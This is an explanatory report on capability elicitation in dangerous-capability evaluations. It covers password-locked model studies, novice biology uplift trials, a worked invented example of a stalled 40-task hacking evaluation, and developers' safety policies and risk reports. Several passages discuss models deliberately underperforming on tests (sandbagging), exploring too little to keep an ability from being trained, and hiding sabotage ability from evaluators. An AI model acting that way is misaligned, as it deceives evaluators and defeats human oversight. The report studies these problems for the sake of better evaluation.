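Most studies can compare only a weaker elicitation method with a stronger one, and even the stronger one may miss some of the model's ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models that normally performed far below an ability they had measured in advance. They then checked how much of that ability different kinds of training recovered. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

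| Training | What it recovered |
|---|---|
| Good worked answers | Most of the ability, often from a single example when answers were long, but only after a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions |
| Worked answers from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own score, but often far less than the true ability |
| Reinforcement learning on programming and code faults | Most of the ability, if the model's first attempts were good enough |
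| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Much less, because the model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce |

The mathematics result is a controlled example of an exploration-bound plateau. The networks could solve the problems, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why reinforcement learning stalled. Good worked answers recovered almost all of the ability on the same task. An evaluator who used only reinforcement learning would have reported a score well below what the networks could achieve.

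This strengthens one part of OpenAI's study. Besides using reinforcement learning, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts at hacking puzzles, and that didn't help either. If gpt-oss had the missing skills but rarely showed them, imitation would probably have brought them out. It isn't certain that gpt-oss lacked the skills, because Greenblatt and colleagues also found that imitation recovers less when the model can't follow the examples well.

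Good examples may not exist for the abilities that matter most. If a model could do something dangerous that no person can do, evaluators could train it only on weaker answers. The results for weaker examples show that this can leave much of the ability undiscovered.

Hofstätter and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Prompting was enough to recover the known ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked for the models they had made most resistant to elicitation. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can change the weights.

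A later study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), reuses two of these models and uses fine-tuning on correct answers as a strong baseline. It also checks that its own method hardly changes accuracy when a model is answering honestly. This control is useful because a method that also raises honest accuracy may be teaching the model something new.

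Real models are probably harder to test than these artificial ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models' weak answers still imitated competent ones, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reinforce. A real model might produce none. A model might also deliberately explore too little during training to keep an ability from being strengthened, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* studies.

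### When strong elicitation overstates the danger

Critics of heavy elicitation worry that it overstates dangerous capabilities. A score that requires expert prompting, hundreds of attempts and a perfect checker may be a poor guide to what an ordinary user could achieve. The best evidence for this concern comes from experiments with people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models from mid-2025. In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without them.

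Only 4 of 77 people in one group and 5 of 76 in the other completed the full sequence, so the trial can't settle whether the models helped with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models had scored well on biology benchmarks, but participants often struggled to get accurate, specific help from them.

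Results were very different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts without language models on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

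Yet the language models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The models' benchmark scores therefore overstate what these novices achieved with them, even though the models helped them a lot. This user-side elicitation gap could narrow as people gain experience or as agents do more of the work without them, so the 2025 results for novices are not a stable upper limit.

Scoring rules can also overstate capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues normally credited a run with its best answer, even when the model couldn't identify which answer was best. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the benchmarks they checked, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In hacking, success is usually obvious, so crediting the best attempt is more realistic. But Wei and colleagues point out that making many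 attempts requires the ability to restart from the same state. A live system may lock an account after several failures, and an attacker who needs 367 attempts is likely to attract attention.

The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on whose abilities the evaluation is meant to predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges no clear stopping point, because further improvement is always possible. A well-funded group with its own programmers might nearly match the results of a worst-case test, while a novice may fall far below the score of an ordinary benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is still unclear whether existing evaluations underestimate or overestimate chemical and biological risks.

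## Working through a stalled capability evaluation

Suppose an evaluator has tested a model on a set of dangerous tasks, and better prompts and longer runs no longer raise the score. The evaluator needs to know whether the model is above or below a threshold, such as the level at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards, but rarely needs to know exactly why the score stalled. If enough verified successes put the model above the threshold, the evaluator can stop and report that. The evaluator has to do more to defend a score below the threshold, because weak elicitation could have produced the same score.

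### Seven steps

| Step | Cost | Result that ends the procedure | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the measurement | A few days of reading failed runs, and a small rerun with twice the token limit | Truncation, refusals, broken tools or a faulty checker explain the failures. Repair the test and start again. | Taking a flat average for a limit when some tasks are too easy to show progress and others are impossible |
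| 2. Count rare successes | Hundreds or thousands of runs per task | Enough tasks succeed at least once to cross the threshold | Treating zero successes as a success rate of zero |
| 3. Compare with the best attempts | Little compute, but a specialist has to read the logs | The best runs cross the threshold and hold up when repeated | Counting a lucky run as ability, or dismissing it as luck without repeating it |
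| 4. Add guidance | A reference solution for each task and a few dozen runs | Hints that an attacker would have anyway lift the score over the threshold | Treating success with help as unaided ability |
| 5. Add search | Software that restores saved states, and a way to judge partial progress | Search finds enough verified solutions | Taking a failed search as proof of inability |
| 6. Fine-tune | Tens of dollars to a million or more, plus training data and access to the weights | The trained model crosses the threshold on tasks outside its training set | Blaming the size of the network when training had no successes to reinforce |
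| 7. Compare model sizes | The earlier steps again for each size | None, since this is the last step | Concluding that the smaller network was too small, when the larger one may only have explored better |

The steps run roughly from the least work to the most, but the order has other reasons too. Checking the test comes first because a broken test makes every later result worthless. Counting unaided successes comes before guidance because a success with guidance might reflect what the guidance taught the model. Fine-tuning comes late because it changes the model, so a success afterwards may reflect something the model has only just learned. Evaluators should also keep each improvement in place for the later steps, since removing one obstacle out of several may barely change the score.

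The weights stay fixed during an evaluation, so the best attempts mainly show which parts of a task the model has managed at least once. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and most runs stop at the third but one reached the seventh. Restarting the model from the saved state at stage seven shows whether it can do the rest. The earlier run serves as a partial solution, which is useful when no person has written one.

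Comparing model sizes gives the hardest result to interpret, because a larger model may also have more knowledge, refuse less often or plan better. The comparison is clearly useful in one case, when the larger model solves a task that no person has completed. That success shows the task is solvable, so the smaller model's failure is informative.

### An invented example with 40 tasks

All the results in this example are invented. A model attempts 40 hacking tasks 64 times each. It solves 15 in nearly every attempt and never solves the other 25, and several rounds of new prompts have not changed this. The evaluators read the failed runs and find no truncation, refusals or broken tools. They then make 1,000 fresh attempts at each of the 25 unsolved tasks, and the model solves 6 of them at least once. It completes 9 more when given partial solutions. It fails the last 10 with every method, including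 search and fine-tuning on worked solutions to similar tasks. A larger model from the same family also fails them.

At AISI's average of about $10 per run, the 25,000 fresh attempts cost $250,000, about ten times as much as the first round. Testing guidance on the 19 tasks still unsolved, with 16 attempts for each of four openings of different lengths, takes 1,216 runs and costs about $12,000. Evaluators who have reference solutions but little money might therefore try guidance first, and skip the fresh attempts for tasks that the model fails even when given 80 percent of the solution. The bound on the unaided success rate for those tasks would then be weaker, at 4.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

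| Tasks | What the evaluators may write | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| 15 solved reliably | The model solves these tasks reliably in the test environment | It would do so against a live, defended target |
| 6 solved in 1,000 attempts | The model can solve these tasks, but rarely | They are out of reach in practice |
| 9 solved with partial solutions | The model completes these tasks from the stated opening, and did not solve them unaided in 1,000 attempts | It can do them alone, or it is no help with them |
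| 10 never solved | The model did not reach a solution under this elicitation, and its success rate is probably below 0.3 percent per attempt | It is not capable of them |

For the 15 reliable tasks, the evidence is strong even with few attempts. A task solved in all 64 attempts has a success rate above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

If the model solved one of the 6 rarely solved tasks only once in 1,000 attempts, its true success rate on that task could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.56 percent. The success may also be a checker error. A checker that wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 10,000 will produce two or three false successes in 25,000 attempts, so someone has to read every accepted run. If the success is real, the task is within reach of any attacker who can retry.

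For the 9 guided tasks, the evaluators have to report how much of the solution the model received and who could supply it. If the missing part is in a textbook, an attacker can find it too, and the evaluators should count the task as within reach. If only a few specialists could provide it, the model may be able to help those specialists but not replace them.

The bound of about 0.3 percent on the last 10 tasks comes from the 3/n rule, with n = 1,000. It depends on several assumptions:

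- The attempts are independent. If they all begin from the same stored plan, 1,000 runs may amount to only a few real tries.
- The prompt, tools, token limit and sampling settings stay the same. The bound does not cover any others.
- The checker accepts every correct solution. If it rejects half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6 percent.
- The model is trying. A model that deliberately fails can do so 1,000 times in a row.

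The bound also applies to only one task at a time. With 25 tasks, there are 25 chances for a misleading run of failures, so for 95 percent confidence that every bound holds, the bound for a task with no successes has to rise to about 0.6 percent.

Pooling the 10,000 failures on the last 10 tasks to get a bound of 0.03 percent would be a mistake, because the evaluators selected these tasks for having failed. If the model's true success rate were 0.1 percent on all 25 tasks, about 9 of them would still show no success in 1,000 attempts each. Pooling those 9 would give a bound of about 0.03 percent, a third of the true rate.

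Even a bound of 0.3 percent is reassuring only if attackers can't afford hundreds of attempts.

### Wording the finding

"Not capable" is a claim about every prompt, tool, budget and training method that anyone might use, and no number of failed attempts can support it. "Not reached under this elicitation" is a claim about one test, which readers can judge only if the evaluators describe the test. For the invented example, a finding might read:

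> With a command line, a web browser and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the model solved 15 of 40 tasks reliably and 6 more at least once in 1,000 attempts. It completed another 9 only when we supplied part of the solution. It did not solve the remaining 10, either with search or after fine-tuning on 300 worked solutions. Without fine-tuning, the success rate on any one of these 10 is probably below 0.3 percent per attempt. We did not test larger budgets or teams of agents.

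The same model solved 37.5 percent (15), 52.5 percent (21) or 75 percent (30) of the tasks, depending on the amount of effort, so a summary has to report the effort next to the share solved. The preview system card for GPT-5.6 similarly plots performance against reasoning effort instead of giving a single score, so a reader can see whether the score was still rising where the test stopped.

Evaluators can still conclude that a model is probably unable to do something if they have wider evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR acknowledged that the tasks could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR also considered past trends and some information from Anthropic, the model's developer, and judged Mythos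 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement is tentative because of the quality of the evidence, and it does not rule out that the model could do much of the work.

Developers often word their own findings with fewer qualifications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. This is a decision about safeguards, and it doesn't require proof that the models have reached the threshold. The card's introduction also states that none of the models reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A negative finding like this depends much more on elicitation, so the test conditions belong in the same sentence.

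### Safety margins and retests

A safety margin is the distance between the measured score and the threshold. It has to cover any ability the elicitation missed and any progress made before the next test.

The guided tasks give a rough idea of how large the margin should be. Suppose the developer in the example has promised stronger safeguards once the model can solve 28 of the 40 tasks within 1,000 attempts. The measured total is 21, but the 9 tasks that the model completes when given partial solutions are the most likely to become solvable with better elicitation. They would bring the total to 30, which is above the threshold. If the threshold were 35, the total would still be 5 tasks short. For time horizons, AISI's results suggest a much larger margin, since a bigger token budget alone lengthened some models' estimated horizons about sevenfold.

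Anthropic's original testing rules set a numerical margin. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that they called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, and set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024 because, it said, specific methods go out of date and nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. At the same time, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason before answering, though it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. Omitting such a technique does little harm when scores are far below the threshold, but it could reverse the finding when they are close. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to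 keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which leaves the size of the margin to judgement.

A finding also expires when the conditions behind it change.

| Change | Why the old finding may no longer hold | What to rerun first |
|---|---|---|
| New model or further training | Success rates may have changed on every task | The tasks that needed partial solutions, then the rest |
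| New tool or agent software | Steps that were impossible may now be possible | Tasks that failed for lack of the tool |
| Larger budget or lower prices | Attackers can afford more and longer attempts | The token-limit check and the long count |
| Newly published methods | Attackers now have hints that they lacked before | The tasks that needed partial solutions |
| Release of the weights | Anyone can fine-tune the model, and nobody can withdraw it | Fine-tuning |

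Lower prices are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. If the cost of a run falls to a tenth of what it was, an attacker who could afford 1,000 attempts can afford 10,000. On a task with a success rate of 0.3 percent, the attacker would get about 30 successes instead of 3.

More testing can also change a finding without any change in the threat. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI assessed that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold. The threshold's definition includes the phrase "with the right tools and access", so a test with poor tools would measure something else.

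### What developers' rules require

The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written for themselves leave most decisions about elicitation to the companies.

| Rules | Elicitation | Timing of tests or reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 1 percent of compute, and a sixfold buffer | Comprehensive tests after three months of improvements |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, and estimate informally how further progress would affect results | Comprehensive tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements |
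| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific rule | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Treat a one-time elicitation as a lower bound | Frequent scalable tests and occasional deeper ones |

Effective compute, which appears in Anthropic's 2024 rules, accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. For example, tripling the computation and using algorithms that are three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

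Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It commits the company to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, with capability evaluations as one example, but doesn't set a number of attempts, a token budget or a standard for fine-tuning. The extra analyses are due when Anthropic publicly deploys a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

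The old 1 percent rule was arbitrary, but outsiders could in principle have checked it. Matching a potential adversary's effort is a better aim, and Google DeepMind set itself a similar one in 2025. But outsiders can't tell whether the company has met that aim unless it publishes its prompts, tools, budgets and numbers of attempts.

Anthropic's policy instead relies partly on outside reviewers. They must know how evaluations can mislead, and their published reviews must cover the evidence and the reasoning. A full external review is compulsory only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Underestimating a model's ability could therefore also remove the duty to have the estimate reviewed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review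 in other cases.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its ability. This is the right way to interpret a plateau in an evaluation, though it doesn't show how far above the bound the true ability might lie. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as one of its research categories, the areas where the company is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. OpenAI says it tests more often because it can now improve models without a major new training run. A schedule tied only to new training runs would miss some of those gains. The framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way.

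### When low risk depends on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. Its part on misalignment first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to cause harm unnoticed. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

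Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

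If a risk is rated low mainly because the model's ability is limited, an error in measuring that ability matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer estimates a 2 percent chance that a model could carry out serious sabotage, a 20 percent chance that it would try if it could, and a 50 percent chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2 percent. If better elicitation raised the first figure to 40 percent, the risk would be 4 percent, twenty times as high. Strong evidence of alignment could offset the error. If the chance that the model would try were only 1 percent, the risk would still be 0.2 percent even at the higher estimate of ability. Jurkovic and colleagues did not find such evidence in the report.

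A misaligned model might deliberately do badly on capability tests, so the misalignment that makes sabotage more likely can also make the model look incapable of it. Repeated sampling does little to counter this. Fine-tuning on good worked answers is more promising. It recovered hidden capabilities in password-locked models, although nobody had trained those models to resist it.

METR's reviews of a different risk, automated research, show how an argument for safety based on a model's limited ability can weaken as models improve. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, which included a small staff survey that counted a missing response as a negative one. Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own evaluations and the lack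 of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy by August to measure further progress. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

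Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the filing, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had assessed that model as below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and acting on expected progress is one way to keep a margin when tests can no longer provide one.

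Outside evaluators rarely have the time or access to supply the missing evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access through Anthropic's API, with the model's reasoning visible. It ran a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Ten days is enough to read failed runs and try some hints, but hardly enough for thousands of attempts per task or serious fine-tuning.
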